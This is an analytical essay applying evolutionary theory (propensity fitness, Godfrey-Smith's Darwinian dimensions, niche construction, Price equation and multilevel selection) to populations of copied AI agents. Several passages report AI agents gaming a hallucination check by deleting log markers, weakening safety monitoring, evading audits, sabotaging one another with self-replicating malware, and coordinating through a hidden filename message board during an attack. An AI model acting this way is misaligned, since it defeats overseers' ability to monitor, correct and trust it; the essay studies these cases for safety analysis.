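"Survival of the fittest" is empty as a law of nature if the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty tried to solve this problem in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass tends to break when dropped, and it is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Mills and Beatty defined an organism's fitness in an environment as the expected number of descendants it will leave there, as quoted in *On the propensity definition of fitness*. Robert Brandon had made a similar proposal in 1978.

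In a standard example, lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other later has children. The twins were equally fit because they had the same tendency to leave descendants. Similarly, an evasive agent that would leave an average of 1.1 copies per round in a company without audits has a fitness of 1.1 there, even if a fire destroys its server before anyone copies it. An agent has a fitness in this sense even when it is the only one in the company, although the rate of selection is then always zero.

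The same agent would leave only 0.9 copies per round in a company with audits, so its fitness depends on where it is. Fitness could still belong to the agent if Jennifer McKitrick is right. She argued in 2003, against many philosophers, that a thing's dispositions need not be intrinsic to it. She counts a disposition as extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on the thing's surroundings, if two perfect duplicates could differ in it under the same laws of nature.

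One of her examples, in the thesis *The metaphysics of dispositions*, is vulnerability. Something vulnerable is susceptible to harm even when nothing is harming it. If the council removes a sea wall, a house behind it becomes vulnerable to flooding even though the house hasn't changed, and the vulnerability is still a property of the house. Likewise, two identical evasive agents can have different fitnesses in different companies, and each fitness can still be a property of that agent.

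Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's account, partly because a simpler one is available and partly because an object seems to keep its dispositions even in a possible world that contains nothing else. A glass would presumably still be fragile in such a world. Fitness could be treated the same way if the environment were made part of the disposition. The evasive agent would then have two dispositions in every environment, one to leave 1.1 copies per round without audits and one to leave 0.9 with them. The choice between McKitrick and Park makes little difference to a scorecard, which would have to name the environment beside the number either way.

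Fitness is still different from selection, which requires agents to differ in fitness. If every agent in a company leaves 1.1 copies, they all have the same fairly high fitness, so none of them is under selection. An agent's fitness can also depend on its rivals, as it did in the company with room for only 1,000 agents. Bouchard and Rosenberg define fitness as a comparison of how well two organisms solve the problems in their environment, so by their definition an agent with no rivals has no fitness.

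High fitness is also poor evidence of high agenticness. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, selection produced agents that were nearly always wrong. People may copy a chain letter dozens of times, even though it can't do anything by itself. Fitness in a specific environment may be well worth recording for safety reasons, but adding it to an agenticness score would make the score a worse guide to what an agent can get done.

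### Copying for skill and copying by luck

A firm might copy one scheduling agent because its prompt makes it good at scheduling, and another because it happened to work for the firm's richest client. The two could leave the same number of copies, but only the first would owe its success to its own features. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith measures this difference with S, the degree to which differences in reproduction within a population depend on the intrinsic features of its members. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives limb length as an example of an intrinsic feature and a lightning strike as an extrinsic one. Boudry and Friederich used Godfrey-Smith's book to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian.

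S is one of five dimensions on which Godfrey-Smith compares populations. The others are how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits, how much variation there is, how far one individual's success comes at the expense of others, and how smoothly fitness changes when an organism changes slightly. He doesn't think the list is complete. Populations that score high on all five are his clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, the kind that can produce complex adaptations such as eyes.

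If S is very low, a population mostly drifts. In Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book with replies by Godfrey-Smith, Daniel Dennett explains that selection is then as good as random because it doesn't favour individuals for any merit of their own. *Fitness as a Function* makes the same point by applying Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* to a population where chance eliminates every organism of one genotype. There has been selection of the surviving organisms but no selection for their genotype. Similarly, the firm selected the agent with the rich client, but not for anything in its prompt.

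The cells of an animal's body are a natural case of low S. A skin cell and an egg cell have nearly the same genes, but only the egg cell can have descendants that outlive the body, and this is because of its location rather than any superiority. Godfrey-Smith argues that the evolution of many-celled bodies made populations of cells less Darwinian than their single-celled ancestors, a change he calls "de-Darwinizing". Dennett mentions cancer as the exception, since cancer cells start competing with their neighbours again.

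A company could similarly draw lots to decide how many copies of each agent to run. S would then be close to zero, and evasive agents would gain nothing by finishing early. The company would also lose the benefit of copying its best agents, which is probably why few companies would do this.

The arithmetic experiment included populations at both extremes. In the two markets, an agent's profits depended on its prompt and on some randomness in the model's answers. In the version without money, chance alone decided which agents left and whose prompts were copied, so S was zero. Only the rules differed, so S describes a population under a particular copying rule, even though it measures how much the agents' own features matter. This supports the view that selection is only partly a property of the agents, because selection requires their features to make a difference, and the environment helps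 determine whether they do.

O'Connor doubts that one number can capture such dimensions. Her example is the smoothness of fitness changes. One population may be moderately smooth throughout. In another, half the possible changes may have no effect on fitness while the rest have large effects. The two could get the same average score yet evolve quite differently. A single score for S could also mislead, for instance if a company chose which coding agents to copy by their skill, but luck determined which sales agents it copied. Godfrey-Smith responds to worries about measurement by giving up precision. He is willing to use only "high", "intermediate" and "low", or even just "high" and "low", and he regards the scheme as a heuristic.

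Researchers could probably measure S better in software than in animals. They could place many duplicates of each agent in randomly chosen jobs, then count how many times managers copied each duplicate. If these counts varied as much among duplicates of one agent as between different agents, S would be near zero.

Luck can also change an agent itself. An agent that spends its first week with an unusually patient client may save useful notes in its memory and perform better from then on. The notes are now part of the agent, though it acquired them by chance. In animals such cases have little effect on evolution, because offspring don't inherit their parents' burns or scars. But if a company copies an agent together with its memory, the copies inherit the notes, and selection can act on them. A population of identical agents could acquire heritable differences in this way even if nobody changed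 a prompt.

### Organisms that change their environment

So far this report has described agents only as having features that the environment rewards or punishes. Biologists often took a similar view of organisms, in which the environment set problems that organisms either solved or failed to solve, and organisms were the objects of forces outside their control. Lewontin objected in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983) that organisms are also subjects, because they choose where to live, use only some parts of their surroundings, and change the conditions they live in.

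He expressed the difference in two pairs of equations. In the picture he rejected, changes in the organism (O) depend on both the organism and its environment (E), but the environment changes by itself:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E)

In his alternative, the organism also affects how the environment changes:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and **dE/dt = g(O, E)**

For the company with evasive agents, O could be the share of evasive agents and E the frequency of audits. If a law fixed how often the company had to audit, the first pair would apply. If the agents' behaviour led executives to order more audits, or the agents got audits cancelled, the second pair would apply.

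Biologists have since developed Lewontin's idea under the name niche construction, notably in a 2003 book of that title by John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman. Beavers build dams, and the ponds change which traits help later beavers survive. People who kept cattle for milk gave an advantage to adults who could digest it, and the gene variants responsible spread in dairying populations. Later generations inherit the changed surroundings as well as the genes.

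Few biologists deny that such things happen, but biologists disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or something that ordinary selection already explains. Richard Dawkins would restrict the term to changes that help spread the genes responsible for them, such as a beaver's dam, and exclude side effects.

The distinction matters for AI agents too. A coding agent that writes tangled code that only it can maintain makes itself hard to replace, so the change benefits the agent that made it. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring may have benefited every agent the monitoring covered. A shared benefit gives the agents that weaken monitoring no advantage over the others, so it doesn't by itself select for more of them.

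An agent can also make conditions worse for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two genetic types of a plant that grow close together. One type grows faster after germination and shades the other, so it gets more energy and produces more seeds. The encyclopedia counts this as natural selection because the cause of the difference lies in the plants. But the fast-growing plants also help create the shade that holds their neighbours back, so the agents that cause a selection pressure can be different from the ones that suffer from it.

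### Adapting by selection, learning and search

The agents in Lo and Zhao's model have a different kind of influence, over their own behaviour and how hard they search for improvements. Each agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and only those that choose the successful action leave copies. A lineage whose members all chose A would therefore die out the first time B succeeded. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members that choose A equals the probability that A succeeds.

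The environment then changes. In Lo and Zhao's main numerical example, the probability that A succeeds rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses A 60% of the time, while all the others still choose it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by its "growth regret", the expected logarithmic growth it loses by not behaving in the best way. If A succeeds with probability p and the population chooses it with probability f, the formula is:

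regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, this comes to about 0.081, so the outdated lineage grows roughly 8% less per generation than the adapted one. Regret is zero when f equals p.

Selection between the two lineages continues under all three of Lo and Zhao's mechanisms, which differ in what the outdated lineage does:

- Darwinian: it keeps choosing A 40% of the time.
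- Lamarckian: in each generation, it closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour.
- Agent-directed: it first produces one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it. An external evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and the lineage then learns from there.

Lo and Zhao simulated this example 200,000 times. The table gives the average number of generations before regret fell to a given share of its starting value.

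| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Once that lineage is common, regret falls by about 15% per generation, compared with about 19% for Lamarckian evolution and 56% for agent-directed evolution with one variant.

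Lamarckian evolution doesn't always beat Darwinian evolution. Lo and Zhao's long-run ranking holds only if learning closes more than a minimum fraction of the gap in each generation, which in this example is 1 − e^(−0.081), or about 7.8%. When learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, while selection alone took 145.

In the model, agent-directed evolution always beats Lamarckian evolution in the long run. This is less surprising than it looks, because every variant moves towards the target and so searching can only help. Lo and Zhao call this assumption a simplification. When a real agent rewrites its own code, some of the new versions will be worse.

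In the model, agents can also weaken the selection they are under. As the outdated lineage learns, its behaviour approaches that of the adapted lineage, so their growth rates converge and selection between them weakens. In Price equation terms, learning reduces the variance among the agents. Learning doesn't change what the environment rewards (A still succeeds 60% of the time), so it isn't niche construction in Lewontin's sense.

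The agents have quite limited control over the process: they choose how many variants to produce, but not how far a variant can move, what the evaluator looks for or how often A succeeds. If variants take no resources to produce, more of them always speed up adaptation, though each extra one helps less. If they do take resources, there is a best number. In one example, each variant takes a twentieth of the resources that a generation's learning does. Adapting then takes the fewest resources with nine variants when one variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half and three when it can close at most a fifth. When a variant can close at most half a percent of the gap, not searching at all takes fewer resources.

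### Searching for the wrong thing

If the evaluator has the wrong target, the outdated lineage approaches it as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and more search speeds this up. The lineage does well by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret never falls to zero.

The adapted lineage keeps growing slightly faster and eventually takes over, but this takes longer the nearer the wrong target is to the right one. In the example above, if the evaluator's target were choosing A 55% of the time instead of 60%, the searching lineage would get very close to 55% within about ten generations. The adapted lineage's advantage would then be about 0.005 per generation. By a rough calculation, it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one agent in 10,000 to half the population, compared with about 110 generations if the outdated lineage had never learned or searched.

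So search can make a mistake too small for selection to remove. In this example that isn't much of a problem, since choosing A 55% of the time is almost as good as choosing it 60% of the time. It would matter more if the evaluator missed a fault that does great harm when it occurs but has no effect on the lineage's growth in most generations, such as occasionally deleting a customer's data.

Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation and human oversight have to keep pace with agents that direct their own search. In the model, the correction comes entirely from a lineage that already had the right behaviour and never changed. Without such a lineage, selection would have nothing better to favour, and the error would be permanent.

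### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built a system of this general kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It takes an agent from an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming benchmarks to see whether it works and can do anything interestingly new. Because the agents write code and are themselves partly code, a version that is better at programming may also be better at producing the next version.

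Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the machine as an example of AI development moving towards an ecosystem scenario. They stress that its exploration is open-ended and that it improves its own ability to write code as well as its benchmark scores. Boudry replies that humans still set the criteria, and compares the designers to corn breeders. The designers chose both benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs to fix) and Polyglot (coding challenges), and an agent's results on these largely determine whether it gets to produce offspring. None of the agents has copied itself outside the experiment.

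The two sides are partly talking about different things. Boudry is right that the agents didn't choose the benchmarks, but Müller and colleagues are also right that the agents help to produce the variation. A coding agent can influence what its successors are like, whereas an ordinary crop such as maize has no influence over which mutations its seeds carry. Lo and Zhao's model has a similar division, in which agents control how much they search and someone else controls the evaluation.

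One incident suggests that Boudry's side of the argument needs qualification. Lo and Zhao report that a descendant agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a check for hallucinated tool use, where an agent reports using a tool it never used. The agent had removed the log markers that the check relied on, without stopping the hallucinations. Humans had designed the check, but the agent changed what a perfect score meant, which in Lewontin's terms is an organism beginning to affect its environment.

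That is still far from an ecosystem scenario. The agent didn't replace the check with one of its own or keep itself running after the experiment, and the researchers discovered what it had done. But it shows that humans can keep choosing the criteria while losing some control over what those criteria reward in practice.

### Causing a pressure and being under one

Causing something doesn't usually make it a property of the one who caused it, so when an agent changes what its environment rewards, the resulting pressure isn't necessarily a property of the agent. A resident who persuades the council to lower a speed limit helps cause the new limit, but the limit is a feature of the road and applies to every driver. Similarly, if a company deleted an agent that had weakened its monitoring but didn't repair the monitoring, the remaining agents would still be under the pressure that the change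 created.

The coding agent with the tangled code is a harder case, because its advantage would disappear if the company rewrote the code from scratch. Dawkins treats a beaver's dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, much as its teeth are, and one could likewise treat the tangled code as one of the agent's traits. Being hard to replace would then be part of the agent. But the company's reluctance to pay for a replacement would still lie outside the agent, and without that reluctance the trait would bring no extra copies.

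Whether an agent is under selection pressure depends on its environment and on the other agents, and this can change while the agent stays the same.

The capacity to be selected is closer to a property of the agent. An agent has this capacity if some of its features affect how many copies it leaves and the copies inherit those features. Even chain letters and viruses qualify. The capacity also depends on how people make the copies. If a company wrote each replacement agent's prompt from scratch, without borrowing from agents that had done well, the replacements would not inherit the features that made those agents successful.

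The best case for the view is that agents can shape selection by affecting which variants exist or what the environment rewards. This capacity comes in degrees, one can assess it in a single agent, and high levels of it require abilities that agenticness schemes already measure, such as acting on complex surroundings without help. An agent can also have it without being under selection. For example, a company could use one auditing agent, which it never copies or replaces, to decide which of its other agents to copy and which to delete. The auditor would have more influence over selection than any agent in the population.

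Efficacy may already cover most of this capacity, since changing a log or an audit is one way of affecting the environment. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's overall impact, so an agent that could edit only one log file might score low for efficacy and still be able to determine which agents a company kept. To catch such cases, an assessor would need to ask which files, tests and people determine how many copies of an agent there will be, and which of them the agent can influence.

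## The view that selection inside a group is a property of the group

If a company has an auditing agent decide which of its other agents to copy, the selection is external to each worker agent but internal to the company, much like promotions and dismissals. One can therefore treat it as a property of the company. It would then belong on a scorecard for teams and companies, even if it doesn't belong on one for single agents.

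Cancer, in which cells start competing with their neighbours again, has the same structure. Much of what favours a tumour cell is in the surrounding tissue, which is outside the cell but inside the patient. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes cancer as multilevel selection "in which we are the groups". So we can say whether selection comes from outside only after specifying the unit, in this case the cell or the patient.

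Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, specifies a unit and an arena for each level of selection. For selection inside a group, the units are the members and the arena is that group. For selection among groups, the units are whole groups and the arena is the population of groups. Gardner avoids the phrase "individual selection" because it could mean selection among the members of one group or among all the individuals in the population. Here, "internal selection" means selection among the members of one group, wherever its causes lie.

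### Two teams of ten

Imagine a company with two teams of ten agents. Sharers add what they learn to their team's common notes. Hoarders read the notes but keep their own findings to themselves. Good notes help everyone on the team, so all its members leave more copies when s, the team's share of sharers, is high. But writing notes takes time, so a hoarder always leaves half a copy more than a sharer on the same team:

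copies per sharer = 1 + 2s

copies per hoarder = 1.5 + 2s

The copies are exact, replace their parents and stay on the same team. Team one starts with eight sharers and two hoarders, and team two with two sharers and eight hoarders.

| | Sharers before | Copies per sharer | Copies per hoarder | Agents after | Sharers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team one | 80% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 27 | 77.0% |
| Team two | 20% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 18 | 15.6% |
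| Whole company | 50% | 2.36 on average | 2.14 on average | 45 | 52.4% |

Sharers become rarer in both teams but more common in the company as a whole. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because most of the sharers are on team one, which ends up 50% larger than team two. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the same reasoning in Darwin, who suggested in 1871 that a tribe with many self-sacrificing members would defeat most other tribes, even though self-sacrifice is bad for the individual.

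George Price, who devised the Price equation, showed in 1972 how to split such a change into a part between groups and a part within them. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, give the formula, which for this example is:

**change = [Cov(team's average copies, team's share of sharers) + average covariance within teams] / average copies**

The teams average 2.7 and 1.8 copies, and their shares of sharers are 0.8 and 0.2. The covariance between teams is 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135. Within each team it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.5), or −0.08. Dividing both by the company-wide average of 2.25 copies gives +0.060 between teams and −0.036 within them. The sum is +0.024, the rise from 50% to 52.4%.

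So selection favours sharing in the company and hoarding in each team, and neither statement corrects the other.

The company's gain is also temporary. If the teams kept growing by the same rule, the overall share of sharers would peak at about 57% after four rounds and fall below 50% by the seventh. By then team one would contain about 95% of the agents, and nearly half of that team would be hoarders. To keep sharers ahead, the company would have to keep forming new teams that differed from one another, for instance by starting each from only a few agents.

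### A second way to split the change

Price's method can show selection between teams even when an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves. Suppose that fast agents leave two copies each and slow agents leave one, whichever team they are on. If 80% of team one and 20% of team two are fast, fast agents rise from 50% to 67% of the company. Price's formula assigns 36% of this rise to selection between teams, only because team one started with more fast agents.

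Okasha and Paternotte discuss an alternative that avoids this, called contextual analysis. It uses regression to estimate how an agent's success depends on its own type when its team's make-up is held fixed, and on the team's make-up when its own type is held fixed. In the example with fast agents, the second effect is zero, so the method attributes the whole change to differences between individuals. For sharers and hoarders, it splits the same total of +0.024 into +0.080 from the team's make-up and −0.056 from the agent's own type.

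Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports a figure for internal selection has to say which method produced it. Contextual analysis gives a better account of what causes the change, but its figure of −0.056 comes from comparing agents across the whole company. Price's −0.036 counts only differences between teammates, which makes it the better measure of what is happening inside a team. Price's method also works when all the members of each team are alike, giving a figure of zero. Contextual analysis can't produce a figure in that case, because an agent's own type always matches its team's make-up.

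### How new individuals form

Strong internal selection seems to count against treating a group as a single agent, and the main evidence comes from the history of life. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, described a series of major transitions in evolution. In several of them, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects came to live in colonies with a queen that breeds and workers that mostly don't. Biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality.

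Each time, the larger unit had to deal with competition among its parts. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, quotes Maynard Smith's view that individuality at the higher level required suppressing disruptive selection at the lower level. Animals do this partly through the way they make eggs and sperm. Each chromosome of a pair has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm cell, so it can't gain at its partner's expense and leaves more copies only if the whole animal has more offspring. This is the "de-Darwinizing" of parts that Godfrey-Smith described.

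The company could also hold a fair lottery by giving every member of a team the same number of copies, 2.7 on team one and 1.8 on team two. The total number of copies would not change, but sharers would rise from 50% to 56% instead of 52.4%, because they would no longer lose ground within teams and would still gain from the difference between teams.

Where nobody can impose such a rule, the members may police one another. In Frank's model, each member puts some effort, a, into policing and some effort, z, into grabbing a larger share of the group's resources. Bars mark the averages for the group. A member's fitness is:

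w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first factor is what the member has left after policing, which reduces it at a rate c, and grabbing, which reduces it at a rate d. The second is the member's share of the resources. Policing divides a fraction ā equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they grab. The third is the success of the whole group, which falls as unpoliced grabbing increases. When policing is complete, the last two factors both equal 1 and a member gains nothing by grabbing.

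If grabbing has no cost (d = 0), policing begins to spread when r < 1 − c, where r is the members' relatedness to their group. At a cost of 0.2, for example, it spreads in groups with a relatedness below 0.8. Policing does better among strangers than among close relatives because, in the model, close relatives already hold back for each other's sake, so policing adds little. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* relaxes some of Frank's assumptions and reports results less favourable to policing. With one change, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness, and another change prevented full policing from evolving.

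Even a group of AI agents made up of copies of one model, which seems to have the highest possible relatedness, may not show restraint. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents into a shared codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. They had the same weights but fought over their differing instructions. Nobody was selecting among them, so the experiment shows that conflict can occur inside a group without internal selection.

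### When a group behaves like a maximising agent

In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen turned the idea that a colony can be an individual into a formal test of when a group can be treated as if it were an agent trying to maximise its own reproduction. The test has six parts, each linking how well groups maximise their reproduction to how selection acts. One part is that no rare new variant should be able to spread if every group is already reproducing as much as it can.

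All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members. Four hold if the members differ but have equal expected success, as under the company's lottery. None holds if the members differ and compete. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species has zero internal selection, but they still think the idea is useful where its effect is negligible.

*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the test to insect colonies in which only the queen reproduces. The workers may differ from her genetically, but they leave no offspring, so there is no selection within the colony. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both control what the colony does. If the workers' genes have any control, though, one link may be trivial unless the workers are related to the queen. An AI system would have a similar structure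 if a coordinating agent started temporary helpers for each job and the developer copied only the coordinator into the next version.

A group of genetically identical aphids could pass the test even if the aphids ignored one another. The biologist George Williams would have denied that they were adapted as a group. He distinguished a herd of fleet deer, which is fast because each deer is fast, from a fleet herd of deer. Okasha and Paternotte think this distinction matters and use contextual analysis to build it into the theory. Like the aphids, twenty copies of one agent working for twenty unrelated customers would have no selection among them and no group agency.

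Biologists also disagree about whether the suppression of competition creates a group individual or is something the group does. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat many of these eggs. In Frank's calculation, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is therefore 3/4 if the queen has had one mate, so she does better by leaving the eggs alone, but 0.3 if the queen has had ten, so she does better by eating them. Gardner and Grafen therefore explain egg-eating by the interests of individual workers. They count it as a cause of the colony's unity but not as an adaptation of the colony. By contrast, Michod (2022) lists the policing of cells among the first true group-level functions.

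Suppression of competition is one of several marks of an individual that biologists have proposed. Clarke (2013) examines six, including policing, an immune response and a boundary in space, and argues that they pick out different sets of individuals. A low level of internal selection is therefore evidence of individuality only on some accounts.

### Selection among groups that outsiders arrange

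Someone outside a group can also arrange for it to be selected as a whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in glowing green or red. Researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and started two new ones from samples of each of the rest. When they chose at random which mixtures to keep, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 cycles. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both strains survived.

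This is a laboratory version of the two-team example. Selection inside each well favoured green cells throughout, and selection among wells counteracted this. The plastic plate, rather than anything the cells did, kept the mixtures apart, and the researchers decided which mixtures died and which reproduced. Rainey calls this kind of outside structure ecological scaffolding. He expects that if it lasts, selection will favour cells whose interactions keep the mixture stable, so the groups could eventually do without the scaffolding.

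Companies already have some of this structure. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a business stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system that someone could copy to a new site. The copy could recruit new staff and run a business much like the first one, and the market could then select among families of businesses. Rainey thinks the people in them would probably keep their jobs only if they followed the system's routines.

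He calls his analysis speculative, and it concerns selection among firms in a market, not selection inside a firm. Selection among firms might reduce selection inside them if firms whose members compete less did better and their copies inherited whatever limited the competition. But the bacteria show that selection among groups can be strong while selection inside them continues, so we can't infer the selection inside a firm from how hard it competes with other firms.

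### What group agency requires

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply the same conditions to groups as to any other agent. An agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act to change its surroundings when the two don't match. A group agent must do this as a group and keep its attitudes reasonably consistent.

A group can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. If they vote on each question separately, the majority finds that the product is safe, that it is profitable and that the company shouldn't launch it. The board can avoid the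 contradiction by voting only on safety and profit and letting the decision follow, but it will then launch a product that two of its three directors would not have launched. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group agent's attitudes can't simply reflect its members' attitudes.

List and Pettit's conditions don't cover selection, such as how the directors got their seats or whether the company will replace them with people who resemble the best performers. List and Pettit do discuss what incentives members need to report honestly and do their part, but as a question of how to design a group well. Internal selection could matter to that question, because it can favour members that stop doing their part.

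### A firm that replaces its worst agents

A firm runs 100 agents, and every week it deletes the five with the lowest output and replaces them with copies of the top five. If differences in output are heritable, selection inside the firm is strong. The firm also has one budget and one plan, records its commitments and revises the plan when the accounts show it isn't working. After twenty weeks it has made 100 replacements, but a customer can still hold it to a contract from the first week. The firm meets List and Pettit's conditions throughout, so strong internal selection doesn't rule out group agency.

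Someone guided by the evolutionary transitions could reply that the firm won't stay an agent for long. Ranking agents by their own output rewards hoarders, because they read the notes and write none. After enough weeks the notes might be empty, leaving the firm with a poor picture of its own situation. This could well happen, but the cause would be what the firm rewards. If it ranked its agents by how much their notes helped others, the same weekly replacement would spread sharing.

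Animals also benefit from selection among their own cells. During an infection, immune cells called B cells mutate, and those whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply most, which makes the body better at defending itself. Individuality seems to require suppressing only the selection that works against the whole.

It also matters whether the most successful members can leave the group. B cells normally die with the body, so they can't survive at its expense. A few cancers can, because their cells pass from one animal to another. Rainey's 2026 paper describes such tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where the cells have become long-lived lineages of their own. If a firm's most successful agents can also run elsewhere, because a supplier sells the same prompt to others or a contractor takes it to another job, selection can favour traits that help those agents spread even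 if those traits ruin the firm.

### A market and a swarm

An open market has selection among its members but isn't a group agent by List and Pettit's conditions. Thousands of owners enter AI agents to bid for jobs, copy the ones that earn most and shut down the ones that lose money, so selection inside the market is strong. But the market has no plan and no procedure for making its members' views consistent, and nobody could negotiate with it or hold it to a promise.

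A recent incident is closer to the opposite case. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. One agent used filenames in a compromised software store as a hidden message board, and others found it, shared attack methods and began calling themselves a swarm. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson allows that contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Neither description requires that anyone copied the successful members or removed the others.

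Anderson does expect selection between swarms. He argues that whatever removes some swarms and not others will favour those with the most persistent goals. He notes that OpenAI cleared the first message board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again. This shows persistence in one swarm, but selection would require several swarms that differed in persistence and some way for later ones to inherit it. Anderson suggests that reports of the incident could reach later models through their training data, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

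### Scoring a group for internal selection

A score for internal selection would describe one trait in one group over a period of time. It would have a sign as well as a size, since selection inside a firm can spread either sharing or hoarding. In the first round, the change in the proportion of sharers was −3 percentage points in team one and −4.4 in team two.

For some groups, the score may come close to an intrinsic property. If a firm uses only its own records to decide which agents to copy, its internal selection depends on its members and its rules, and one could measure it without looking beyond the firm. In other groups, selection among the members depends on outside causes. If customers choose which members of a team get more work, and the team copies the busiest, a change in the customers' tastes could reverse the selection without any change in the team.

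An assessor would also have to decide whether to count selection that could start but hasn't. If ten agents on a team are identical, there is no selection among them now, even if their manager copies some more than others. But selection would begin if someone changed one agent's prompt in a way that made the manager copy it more. It couldn't begin under a lottery that gave every agent the same expected number of copies. Okasha and Paternotte show that the biological theory has the same ambiguity. The best case for a group adaptation is a group with identical members if one counts only variation that is present, but a group with equally successful members if one counts variation that might appear. Counting variation that might appear seems more useful for safety, because developers change prompts often.

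Internal selection does not measure agency. The firm and the market both have a lot of internal selection, but only the firm is an agent. A low score is also weak evidence of agency, since twenty isolated copies of one agent would get the same score as a well-coordinated team of identical agents. At most, the score could be a sign that a group agent may lose its ability to act as a single agent.

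The score is more useful as a measure of the risk that a group's behaviour will change even though nobody has decided to change it and no member has changed. Team one is 80% sharers when the company tests it. At the rates in the example, that falls to 66% after four rounds and 51% after seven, so the company could use the score to work out how soon it needs to test the team again.

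## The view that selection makes agents, or is itself like an agent

Natural selection shaped how a fox stalks rabbits and hides from dogs. Some philosophers conclude that a history of selection is part of what it is to have a goal. A bolder idea is that selection is itself a kind of agent, or that the lineage or population it acts on is one. These claims need separate arguments, because a process can produce agents without being an agent itself.

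Biologists don't agree on a meaning of "agent" that would settle either claim. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some reject the term for any organism except humans, while others think agency is fundamental to all life. *Biological agency*, a critical review of recent work, rejects the idea that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain how organisms pursue goals. But even a complete explanation of where goals came from wouldn't show that having goals requires a history of selection.

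### What a trait is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump.

Christopher Boorse soon found a problem case for Wright's formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by the formula releasing gas is its function, which seems wrong. Similarly, an AI agent that accidentally switches off the monitor that would have got it deleted is still running because of what it did, but one accident doesn't seem enough to give it a purpose.

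Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoid such cases by requiring a history of copying or selection. For Millikan, a thing has a "proper function" if it descends from things that had a certain effect, and that effect helps explain why the copies exist. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of that type. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no function. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because of what hearts did for the animal's ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such accounts generally also accept other natural processes of selection, so the copying of AI agents could arguably qualify.

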